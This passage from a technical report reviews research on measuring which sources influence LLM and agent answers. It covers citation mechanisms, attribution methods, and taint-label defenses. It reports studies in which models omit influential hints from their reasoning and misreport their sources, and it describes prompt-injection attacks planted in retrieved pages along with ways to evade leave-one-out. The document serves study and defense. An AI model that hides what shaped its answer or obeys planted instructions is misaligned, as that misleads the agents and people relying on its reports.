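In two studies from 2026, researchers examined models' internal workings to find out what a citation or a statement about sources depends on. In the first, *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the highest rate in the table above. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" along with one short document, which either contained the answer or gave a similar fact about something else. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured whether the model had become more likely to open a citation bracket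 or to end the sentence.

Citation seems to start with a name that appears in both the document and the question. Processing "Uganda" in the document changes how the model represents the same word in the question. Copying the model's internal state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's text was identical in both. Many components in later layers then contribute, so the citation is easy to disrupt but hard to produce.

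Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on its citation, as one would expect if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. They could also restore more than 90% of missing citations by slightly amplifying the components involved, which barely changed the answers. They suggest that the model may cite in parallel with answering, guided by shallow cues such as names. This would help to explain why a few planted words can attract a citation. But they didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't show that the two processes are separate, and they studied only one model.

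An agent can also state its source after answering, which seems to work differently. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document. After the model answered, they edited its cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text for use as the model continues. They then asked the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

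Removing the document from the cache never changed what the model said about its source. Replacing it with another document didn't either, although the model could quote the replacement. But when the cached state of the question and answer was copied in from a run with a different document, the model's statement followed the copied state in every eligible case, even though the words of the question and answer were the same in both runs. The model was therefore drawing on a trace left when it answered, rather than rereading the document to check for a match.

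This result is more encouraging for reliance claims than the results on citations, because it means a later statement can depend on how the model processed the question. It doesn't show that the statement is accurate. The trace may record only that the document contained a suitable answer, and Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish this from the model having used it. A harness that shortens or summarises the conversation before asking for sources might also lose the trace, because the model would then process different text.

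### Influences missing from the written reasoning

Omissions are harder to study with ordinary pages, because experimenters first have to know that a page influenced the answer. Many studies therefore add a hint to a question and look only at cases where it changed the answer. In 2025, Anthropic did this with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. It used six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or a clue in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

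Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and they depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The low figures from 2025 are therefore not typical of all reasoning models. Such figures also depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart.

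A receiver usually gets the answer without the reasoning. In Young's keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question has no natural place for it. If so, a dedicated field might help.

An agent, though, gets most outside information through tools instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this makes a difference. In one scenario, a user asks about a county's vote on resettling refugees, and the same text revealing the user's political leanings appears either in the user's message or in a tool result. For answers that followed those leanings, Gema and colleagues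 counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, stated this less often when the information came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails or browser history than when a summary included it. Tests that put hints in the user's message may therefore underestimate how often agents fail to mention what they read on a page.

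They also told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how each piece had shaped the answer, much as a harness would to fill in a reliance field. This instruction narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed the gap mainly by making the models less open about information in the user's message.

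These results don't transfer directly to page C. The added text was about the user's preferences rather than facts about the world, and a model may treat the two differently. The experimenters also wrote the tool call, so the models never chose what to look up. Finally, the count measures whether the reasoning recorded a decision, which isn't quite the same as whether the information caused the answer.

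### Current models and agents that run their own searches

The two recent studies of citations, by Khan and Bhuyan and by Abbas and colleagues, used open models with at most about 14 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues' test for memory could in principle run on any model, but their detection methods need word probabilities that the closed frontier models don't provide. More capable models might use memory without citing it, or misattribute it, less often, but the rate could also keep rising with capability as it did within the Qwen family.

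Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence on stronger models, and they count both failures to name an influential source and claims to have used one that made no difference. They asked 11 models that they class as frontier models factual questions in which the user suggested an answer. The models had to end each response with a line naming any information the answer relied on. Nine of the 11 named the user's suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The other two named influential suggestions more often, but they also named many that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini named 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of those that made no difference, and GPT-5.5 named 55% and 23%.

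To combine the two errors, they average the share of influential suggestions that a model names and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(named | influential) + P(not named | not influential)]

A model that guesses, always names the suggestion, or never names it would score 0.5. GPT-5.5 scores ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66, matching the best result among the 11 models. GPT-5 mini names more of the influential suggestions but scores only 0.53.

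This is weak support for a record field that relies on the model's own report of what influenced it. However, the test used user suggestions, and the models may be better or worse at reporting the influence of retrieved pages. Admitting that a user's suggestion changed the answer could also be a special case, since the user already knows about the suggestion.

A clearer instruction doesn't seem to solve the problem. When an open model was told to name information only if the answer would change without it, its balanced accuracy stayed near chance, at 0.51. A precise definition in a protocol's specification would therefore help receivers interpret the field, but it wouldn't make the model's statements accurate. A model trained to acknowledge influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but still only 0.50 in its answer.

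Training models on the statement itself did work. Zhou and colleagues ran each question with and without the extra information, corrected the final line of each response to match the measured influence, and trained the model on the corrected responses. Balanced accuracy across four open models rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The training covered an agent's main inputs: user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting the other kinds. After the full training, one model was still wrong in about one in six responses. A trust label could usefully record whether the model had this training.

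The available studies of agents that do their own searching measure something slightly different. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026) examined three open-source systems in which several agents search the web, pass notes to one another and write a report. They took sentences that needed a citation and compared each with everything the agent writing it had received. They counted a mistake if that material didn't support the sentence, or if the necessary citations were missing or incomplete.

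In the MS-Agent system, the main agent ran on GPT-5 and made mistakes in 16.8% of sentences. The agent that wrote chapters ran on GPT-5 mini and made mistakes in 61.6%, while the agent that summarised single documents ran on the even smaller GPT-5 nano and made mistakes in only 0.9%. The difficulty of keeping several sources apart seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the model. In another system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the main agent, and most of its mistakes were citation errors rather than unsupported content.

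Giving the main agent the original snippets instead of another agent's notes, and instructing it to avoid uncited information, together raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%. This is modest evidence for sending a record of the source text between agents as well as the sender's account of it. But Hirsch and colleagues judge by whether one text supports another, so when they count a citation as missing, that doesn't prove the source influenced the sentence. Their automated judge also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

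The GPT-5.4 agent in *CITECHOICE* chose its own searches. The experimenters then kept the search results fixed, changed only how one page presented its content, and had the agent write its final answer again. A page rewritten as structured text, with headings and lists, received an average of half a citation more per answer than the same page as prose, but the total number of citations didn't rise. In one case, a page about passport rules received no citations as prose and several as structured text, although both versions contained the rule. So presentation can also affect the citations of a much stronger model than Khan and Bhuyan's. The experiment measured which pages the agent cited, not which ones it relied on.

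Leave-one-out tests can find influential pages that an agent didn't cite. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model was asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two documents, so its citations were perfect by the usual standards. But removing each of the ten retrieved documents in turn showed that the citations were a poor guide to what affected the output. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the list of citations.

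A single example can't show how common this is, and a change in the list of citations is less serious than a change in the answer. Some changes in such tests may also be due to chance. When *CITECHOICE* regenerated answers from identical search results, 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed. A developer who wants an error rate for a current agent would therefore need to freeze its search results, remove the pages one at a time, and rerun the unaltered version enough times to measure how much the output varies by chance.

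## Whether influence can be measured instead of reported

A developer who froze the search results and removed pages one at a time would get an error rate for the agent's citations and a measure of each page's influence that doesn't depend on the model's own report. If these measurements were accurate and took little compute, a protocol could carry them instead of the agent's own account. The second agent would then learn that page C mattered even though the first agent never mentioned it.

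*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "context attribution" for finding the parts of the context that led a model to generate a particular statement. Ideally, an attribution method returns nothing when the model answered from its training. These methods must meet a higher standard in a protocol than in research, because the receiver has to act on a number computed by a party it doesn't know.

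### Removing one page at a time

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so anyone who can see those probabilities can work out how likely the model was to write a given answer. Leave-one-out compares that likelihood with and without a page. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it in this way, with the notation simplified here:

influence of page s = log p(answer | question, all pages) − log p(answer | question, all pages except s)

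The model processes its existing answer twice, once with every page in its context and once without page s, and doesn't generate a new one. A positive result means the page made the answer more likely. Because the measure uses a logarithm, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts the same as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Five pages take six passes through the model, and a context split into 98 sentences takes 99.

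The same formula works for a single sentence of the answer. It can measure what influenced the date, but it can't directly measure the effect of page C, because the agent left the caveat out and there are no words to score. Someone would have to think of the caveat, write it down, and check whether removing page C makes it more likely. Another method is to generate the answer again without page C, as in the ten reruns of the three-block message. This can reveal an omission that nobody had thought of, but it takes more compute, and the new answer may differ from the old one for unrelated reasons.

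ContextCite removes many parts at once. In each trial it keeps or drops every sentence at random, with even odds, and records the probability of the original answer. It then fits a linear model to the results:

log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the answer, vᵢ is 1 if the trial kept sentence i and 0 if not, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The fit uses LASSO, which sets most of the weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The method can then use fewer trials than there are sentences, and in one example 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

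Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that, with 32 trials, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three baselines that need less computation on two small open models. They also planted malicious instructions in the context. When an attack worked, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is the best evidence for sending measurements, since a model that has obeyed a hidden instruction may well omit the page containing it from its own account. But an attack that controls the answer is a single, very strong influence, so it is easy to find.

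### When two pages agree

Pages A and B both give the date. Suppose the model's probability of writing "1 March 2027" depends on them as follows, with pages C, D and E present in every case. The figures are invented.

| Pages in the context | Probability of "1 March 2027" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| B without A | 0.88 |
| A without B | 0.87 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Using plain differences instead of logarithms for simplicity, leave-one-out gives page A an influence of 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 and page B 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03. Yet removing both pages lowers the probability by 0.70. A receiver that saw only the two small numbers might conclude that the model knew the date from training, when without the two pages it would have given that date only one time in five.

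Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by adding the pages one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each page contributes.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| B, then A | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.345 | 0.355 |

The two averages sum to 0.70, the value of the pair, as Shapley values always do.

ContextCite's random removals also avoid the blind spot, because some trials drop both pages. A straight-line fit to the four probabilities, without LASSO, gives the same weights of 0.345 and 0.355. But it also predicts an impossible probability of 1.06 when both pages are present, which is why the method fits log odds instead. The log-odds fit predicts a probability of 0.35 when neither page is present, but the true value is 0.20. A linear model assumes that the effects of pages add up, so it can assign weight to both A and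 B but can't represent that either one would have been enough.

The right number depends on what the receiver wants to know. If it wants to know whether the agent would still have given the date without page A, the right number is 0.02, because page B would have supplied the date instead. If it wants to know whether the date depends on the two pages at all, the right number is 0.70. Removing page A lowers the probability by 0.02 if B is there and by 0.67 if it isn't, so the Shapley value of 0.345 does not measure either of these. It divides credit between the pages, which would be useful for paying publishers.

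None of these numbers identifies which page the model took the date from, and when both pages were in the context, there may be no correct answer. It would be harsh to call the agent's citation of page A unfaithful because of a score of 0.02. Removing either page alone would not have changed the date, so a test that removes one page at a time misses the influence that A and B clearly had together. A protocol that carries measured influence therefore needs a way to report on groups of pages.

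*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for a single query tend to repeat one another in this way, and that exact Shapley values are feasible only for a small number of documents. The number of combinations doubles with each document, from 32 for five documents to more than a trillion for 40. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids this growth in computation by having a model judge how well each source supports each point in the answer and then dividing the credit. This is quick, but the credit reflects support rather than influence, so a field labelled "Shapley value" means little unless the sender also states what the value measures.

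A hostile publisher can also easily evade leave-one-out by duplicating text. If the text of page C appeared on two sites and the agent read both, removing either copy might change nothing, and both would look harmless.

### Cheaper estimates

Liu and colleagues used three shortcuts to speed up leave-one-out for large models. They reuse the computation for all the text before the removed part, which made it about 1.6 times as fast. They also remove whole paragraphs first, then examine single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. The largest speedup comes from using a smaller model from the same family to compute the scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers. Even a 1-billion-parameter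 model reached 0.88. Together, the shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times as fast, and up to 30 times as fast as generating the answer. Because they approximate leave-one-out, they have the same trouble with pages that agree.

Another approach uses attention weights, which a model computes anyway and which reflect how much each of its internal components, called heads, draws on each earlier word. In some models, a simple average of these weights measures influence poorly. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that learns which heads predict the effect of removing text. Training takes about 64,000 passes, once per model. After that, scoring the sources of an answer takes less than half the time of a single pass. A company that runs its own model could therefore attach scores to every answer with almost no extra computation,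 but outsiders would need access to the model's internals.

Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, use earlier results to choose what to remove from the context next, instead of choosing at random. This reduces the number of model queries by up to 30%. Their method needs only the probabilities of the words in the answer, so it also works through an API that returns them.

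A page can also influence an answer through text the model wrote earlier. The model might note in its reasoning that "there is no transition period" and later rely on the note without drawing on page C again. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses this with a method called CAGE, which scores the influence of each piece of text on every later piece and multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt. The paper reports average improvements of up to 40% in how well the scores match the model's behaviour. To keep the calculation stable, CAGE assumes that influence combines linearly and sets negative influences to zero. Page C made a caveat less likely, which is a negative influence, so CAGE would give it a zero even if someone wrote out the caveat and scored it.

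When a model writes a single answer from a fixed set of pages, the computation needed to measure the pages' influence is no longer a serious obstacle, at least for whoever runs the model.

### ProvenAI's four verdicts

*ProvenAI* comes closest to producing the kind of label a protocol might carry. It removes each retrieved document in turn, generates the answer again, and combines the result with the citations to assign one of four labels.

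| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

The software had no access to word probabilities, so it compares the texts. The influence score is

φ = 0.8 × (share of words that changed) + 0.2 × (share of citations that changed)

where each share is one minus the overlap between the old and new sets. If the model always picks its most probable next word, a changed answer does show that the removal shifted its predictions. An unchanged answer shows much less. The probability of the next word could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the output, so a verdict of "low influence" doesn't mean that the document had no influence.

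The paper's main claim is that there is a "citation-influence gap", where citations pass an audit perfectly while other documents shape the answer. Its only evidence is the example of the two film-makers, where one of the two cited documents counted as a hallucinated citation and seven uncited ones counted as influential. The paper also reports results for 7,405 questions, but the removal tests were off in that run because they would have multiplied the cost by about eleven. The run measured the accuracy of the answers and citations, and it gives no evidence of how common the gap is.

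The threshold for counting a document as influential is also a problem. It is the median score of the documents retrieved for each question, subject to a minimum, so normally at least half of them count as influential by design. In the worked example, the ten documents' scores averaged 0.97 out of 1, so even the lowest was at least about 0.65. The "hallucinated citation" therefore had a large measured effect but fell below the median. Removing almost any document changed nearly every word of the answer, so the score probably reflects how easily the 3-billion-parameter model rewords its answer. The example shows that this model's output was unstable, but it is weak evidence that seven uncited documents shaped the conclusion.

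The paper's proposal for an audit record is more convincing. The record would list the documents retrieved, the documents cited, the verdict on each one and the conditions under which the influence scores can be trusted. Without those conditions, scores from two systems can't be compared.

### Finding answers that came from memory

Measurement could also show when a model answered from memory and added a citation afterwards. Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods for detecting this, using claims that their value-substitution test had already traced to memory or to the passages. As with the support checkers, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

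| What the method looks at | Average score over six models |
|---|---|
| Predictions at the disputed word, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| Predictions over the whole sentence, with and without the passages | 0.67–0.70 |
| Leave-one-out, largest effect of any passage | 0.61 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on one model, with 64 random removals per claim, and it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. They suggest that redundancy explains the low scores. If several passages contain the date, or the model also knows it, removing one passage has little effect, wherever the model got the date.

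These methods are meant to measure how much a passage contributes to an answer, not whether the answer came from memory. The low scores show that a receiver can't use leave-one-out to tell a faithful citation from a post-rationalised one, but the method may still measure contribution accurately.

The best method compares the model's predictions with and without the passages, but only for the disputed word, such as the year. Its score of 0.79 depends on the checker knowing which word to examine. When the method had to examine every number in the answer, its score on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Predictions made with the passages present were useless on their own, because a remembered date and a copied one look the same when a supporting passage is in the context.

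Even the best method mostly detects what the model knew. It scored only 0.65 on claims that the model could have made without the passages, which is where a receiver most needs help. Abbas and colleagues also calculated that if a missed case is c times as bad as a false alarm, flagging suspicious citations is worthwhile only when more than 1/(1 + c) of the flags are right. If the two errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be right, and the best rate they found was 45%. If a missed case is three times as bad, more than a quarter must be right, and flagging would have reduced the total harm from errors on three of the six models, by 3% to 32%. A developer with a strong reason to fear false citations might accept that, but it is a poor basis for a field that every receiver would get.

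### When a page changes the next search

These methods all assume that the pages are fixed, but an agent decides what to read next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent then searched for her name and found the party. Deleting the first passage from the finished transcript and rescoring the answer would barely change the score, because the passage about the party would still be there. But without the first passage, the agent would not have known whom to look up.

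*LOTAPO* (2026) uses a method that needs little compute. It replaces one search and its results with a marker, leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged, and rescores the correct answer. This works as a training signal, but in the Hawaii case it would give the first passage too little credit. In the running example, page C may have stopped the agent from searching for transition rules. Rescoring can't show what that search would have found, so the only direct test is to remove page C at the point where it arrived and rerun everything after that.

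Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did this on a large scale. They had an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B answer 1,000 HotpotQA questions with up to four searches each, then deleted each passage it had read and reran the rest. After excluding runs that ended after one turn, they had 23,322 comparisons. They gave each passage a combined score for its effect on the answer, on the quality of the next search and on the number of turns. This score had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much the passage helped a model that saw only that passage and the question.

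The paper describes 35.7% of the passages as essential to the run but useless to the lone reader. It acknowledges that this isn't a separate finding. Only 3.3% of passages helped the lone reader, so the two measures would have produced a figure of 35.6% even if they were unrelated. "Essential" is also too strong, because a passage qualified if its combined effect was even slightly positive, and the median effect on all three measures was zero. On average, deleting a passage slightly improved the answer. Some of the measured effects may therefore reflect an agent that changes course when anything changes.

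The lack of correlation still matters for protocols because it suggests that a search engine's relevance score, which Strauss and colleagues want providers to disclose, can't be used to measure influence in a run with several searches. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also compared two standard relevance scores with the effect of deletion and again found almost no correlation.

Measuring a new page's effect on only the agent's next action avoids some of the difficulty. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) compares how likely that action was with the page visible and with it hidden. According to the paper, scoring all later actions mixes the page's effect with those of later pages and reasoning. Scoring only the next action also worked better as a training signal, with an average F1 score of 0.456 against 0.342 for scoring the whole remaining run. A provider could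 use the same comparison to report that page C changed the next search, but not how it affected the final answer.

### Tracing influence through the agent's own notes

Attribution can also fail on long transcripts. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline conversation in which an agent promised a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. The promise depended on the customer's stated health reason and on an insurance field in a booking record. A single round of attribution instead identified a recent message that confirmed the cancellation and contained nothing about insurance. The agent had already incorporated the original sources into its own intermediate text, and one round did not trace back far enough to reach them.

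Their remedy is to repeat the attribution. The software finds the messages the promise drew on, then the messages those drew on, and so on until it reaches something the user or operator wrote. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the call that requested that result and looks for the source of the call's inputs. On one set of customer-service conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%.

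The method needs only the transcript, so an outsider can run it with an open model even if a closed model wrote the conversation, as Tang and colleagues did with conversations written by GPT-4.1. However, an open model's attention can't reveal what happened inside GPT-4.1. It shows where the information in a sentence could have come from, which is closer to finding support than to measuring influence. Other language models also produced most of the reference answers, with people checking samples, so the 87% measures agreement with those answers, not with what caused the output.

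### How many reruns a measurement needs

Rerunning an agent doesn't always give the same result. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted models vary even at a temperature of 0, the setting that should always select the most probable word, because the numerical results depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing. Some current models don't let users set the temperature. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed replays exactly. For other setups, Shah recommends many reruns and a confidence interval.

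The three-block message reported ten reruns without each page, too few to estimate precisely how often the answer changes. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 98% for page C, where nine of the ten answers changed, and from 0% to 28% for page A, where none did. The message should also have included reruns with all five pages present. A tester would need nearly 4,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.90 and 0.88, but someone with access to the probabilities could read it off one pass of each.

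The computation required grows quickly with the length of the run. Suppose an agent reads 40 pages at even intervals, and a tester removes each one and reruns the remainder ten times. Those 400 partial runs take about as much computation as 200 complete ones. The agent will also issue new searches during the reruns, and the live web may have changed since the first run. If the agent can send messages or place orders, the tester has to replace those tools with simulations. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope.

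Reruns are also hard to interpret. If a tester makes the agent redo an early, irrelevant step, all the later decisions happen again too, and one of them may come out differently, making the early step seem to have mattered. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome by more than chance. For failures that need two mistakes together, the tool estimates Shapley values, which divide responsibility among the steps. In an artificial case with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant one, it assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the responsible steps and about 0 to the other. So far, Shah has validated the tool only on artificial cases like this, where the right answer is known in advance.

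### Who could sign a measurement

The company that runs the model is best placed to measure influence. It has the probabilities and attention weights, and with a method like AT2 it could score every answer as the model writes it. But it would be reporting on its own product, and few outsiders could check the result without those probabilities.

The operator of the harness can remove pages and rerun the agent through the ordinary API. It already holds the prompts and tool results, so it doesn't have to disclose them to anyone, but it has to pay for every rerun. An independent testing service would be more credible to a stranger, but it would need the full context, including any confidential documents and the operator's instructions. It would also need access to the same version of the model, which the provider may withdraw.

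Neither a signature nor attested hardware would show that the method suits the question. A sender could exploit this by choosing leave-one-out to make pages A and B look irrelevant, or Shapley values to make them appear to account for nearly all the influence, and the signed calculation would be correct either way.

The safest remedy is to send the comparisons themselves instead of a single score:

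```
computed
  vouched for by:      testing service (signed)
  statement scored:    takes effect on 1 March 2027
  model:               name and exact version
  method:              pages removed, original answer rescored
  later steps rerun:   no
  all five pages:      0.90
  without A:           0.88
  without B:           0.87
  without A and B:     0.20
```

A receiver can work out either the leave-one-out scores or the Shapley values from these four figures, and it can see that the tester didn't check whether a page had changed a later search.

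How much of this the receiver can recheck depends mainly on its access to the model. With an open model, the recorded pages and the full prompt, it can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same figures. With a hosted model, it can only rerun the agent several times and check whether the results fall within the reported interval. Agent2Agent hides the sender's model, tools and plan by design, so the receiver can't rerun the sending agent. It could give the five pages to its own model, but that would measure how they influence a different model. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues stress that their scores apply to one agent's reading of a document, not to the document itself.

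Requesting a specific test would be more practical than attaching a measurement to every answer. The second agent can see from the log that page C came from an open posting site. It could ask the first agent's operator to rerun the task 20 times with page C and 20 times without it, and return all 40 answers. The test would take 40 runs however many pages the first agent read, and the second agent could itself check the answers for the missing caveat.

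## When the receiver needs every input and when only the influential ones

Forty reruns may be reasonable before a company withdraws products from sale, but not before someone adds a date to a calendar. How complete the list of inputs has to be depends on what the receiver will do next, because the list can be wrong in two ways. It can include a page that had no effect on the answer, such as D, or omit one that did, such as C when the first agent names only A.

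| Decision at the next hop | Cost of an extra entry | Cost of a missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer may trigger an action | A blocked action or a request for approval | A stranger's page causes the action |
| Which outputs a withdrawn page affected | One unnecessary recheck | An error stays in use |
| Whether the date is right | A minute spent on the wrong page | Usually nothing, if another page gives the date |
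| Which publishers to pay | Less money for the pages that helped | An unpaid publisher |

The decision about actions has by far the most developed theory, which goes back to work on computer security in the 1970s.

### Taint labels and the conservative rule

Suppose the stock agent will rely on the compliance plan when it withdraws products. Its developer doesn't want a stranger to be able to cause a withdrawal by posting a web page. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft researchers enforce this kind of restriction with taint labels. A taint label is a security mark on data, such as "untrusted" or "private", that passes to whatever a program computes from the data.

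The untrusted label is more restrictive than trusted, and secret is more restrictive than public. When a program combines several pieces of data, the result takes the least restrictive label that covers all of them, an operation written ⊔. A label can also be a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read text derived from both.

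In ordinary code, a programmer can often see which variables a result depends on. A language model offers no such view, because any word in its context may affect any word it writes. Costa and colleagues therefore use a conservative rule, under which the model's output takes the combined labels of everything the model read. If the developer trusts the sites behind every page except C, the rule gives

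label(answer) = trusted ⊔ trusted ⊔ untrusted ⊔ trusted ⊔ trusted = untrusted

A tool result also inherits the label of the request that produced it. If the agent opened pages D and E after reading C, something on C may have led it to open them, so D and E are labeled untrusted too, whatever sites they come from.

Software outside the model checks the labels before each tool call. It allows a consequential call, such as withdrawing a product, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. It allows a call that sends information out only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read the information.

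The rule is safe because it doesn't depend on knowing which page mattered. If page C contains a hidden instruction and the model obeys it completely, the model may request a withdrawal, but the request carries the untrusted label and the software refuses it. This protection works only if the labels on the incoming pages are right, every tool passes its labels on, and every consequential call goes through the check. The developer also has to trust the user's messages, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions. If the trade association behind page B publishes posts from strangers, B has the wrong label and the rule won't help.

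### How everything becomes untrusted

Costa and colleagues measured how much this safety limits what agents can do, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in four settings with hidden instructions planted in some of the data. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, 152 of the planted attacks succeeded without label checks and none succeeded with them. The table shows how many of the users' tasks the agents completed without an attack.

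| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The travel tasks were hardly affected because many of their tools are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private information leaks. In the other settings, a single untrusted email or file often blocked the rest of the task.

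Longer runs make this worse, because under the conservative rule labels accumulate and never come off, which security researchers call label creep. If each step has a 5% chance of bringing in something untrusted, the chance that the context is still trusted after 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Once the context is untrusted, an agent that has also read one private file can neither act nor send a message to an outsider. The labels also spread to the next agent, as the accumulated marks in SEP-1913 would.

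FIDES, the system in the last row, limits the spread by hiding untrusted text from the main model. The harness stores page C in a variable, and the main model sees only the variable's name. If the main model needs something from the page, it sends a question to a second model that has no tools, and it can restrict the reply to a fixed format such as yes or no. A developer may decide that a yes-or-no reply is safe to act on, since one bit is too short to contain an instruction.

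Restricting the format protects well against hidden instructions but poorly against false information. In the running example, even a one-bit reply can cause the error. If the main model's query is whether products already on sale get a transition period, page C leads the second model to return "no", and the caveat disappears.

### Regenerating the answer from fewer pages

Another way to reduce label creep is to produce the answer again from fewer inputs. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in four steps:

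1. The model answers from all the pages, and the software keeps the answer as a draft.
2. The software looks for a less restrictive label whose pages would, on their own, have made the draft almost as likely.
3. The model answers again, with only those pages in its context.
4. The software returns the new answer with the new label and discards the draft.

To decide whether the draft is "almost as likely", they use perplexity, a standard measure of how much a text surprises a model. For a draft of n words to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

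perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A set of pages passes if using only those pages raises the draft's perplexity by no more than a threshold λ. If the model gives every word of the draft a probability of 0.8 with all five pages, the perplexity is 1.25. If the probability falls to 0.7 with only the trusted pages, the perplexity rises to 1.43. This increase of 0.18 is within the threshold of 0.2 used for agents.

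The search goes through labels instead of every possible set of pages. With only two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted", the search needs a single comparison. If every page has its own label, each additional page can double the number of comparisons.

If D and E inherited C's label, only A and B are trusted. Both give the date, so "1 March 2027" remains likely without the other pages and the comparison succeeds. The comparison does not detect page C's influence, because a caveat missing from the draft has no words to score. This does no harm, because the model now answers from A and B. The caveat probably comes back, and the agent drafting the plan receives an answer that C's text did not influence.

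The main strength of Siddiqui and colleagues' method is that the software controls which pages the model receives in step 3, even if the selection in step 2 is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it. The new label is therefore safe without an accurate measure of influence, though an inaccurate one can make the answer worse.

A plain retrieval record can therefore become more informative without anyone having to believe the model. The log of the second run contains only pages A and B, so the answer's retrieved sources are limited to two pages instead of five, and the number of accounts compatible with the log falls from 32 to four. Supporters of sending only verifiable records can accept this, because the shorter list is still a record of what the harness returned.

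The harness has to discard every copy of the draft. If the draft stays in the first agent's context, or in notes the agent reads later, page C still influences the agent through it.

### How well the selection works

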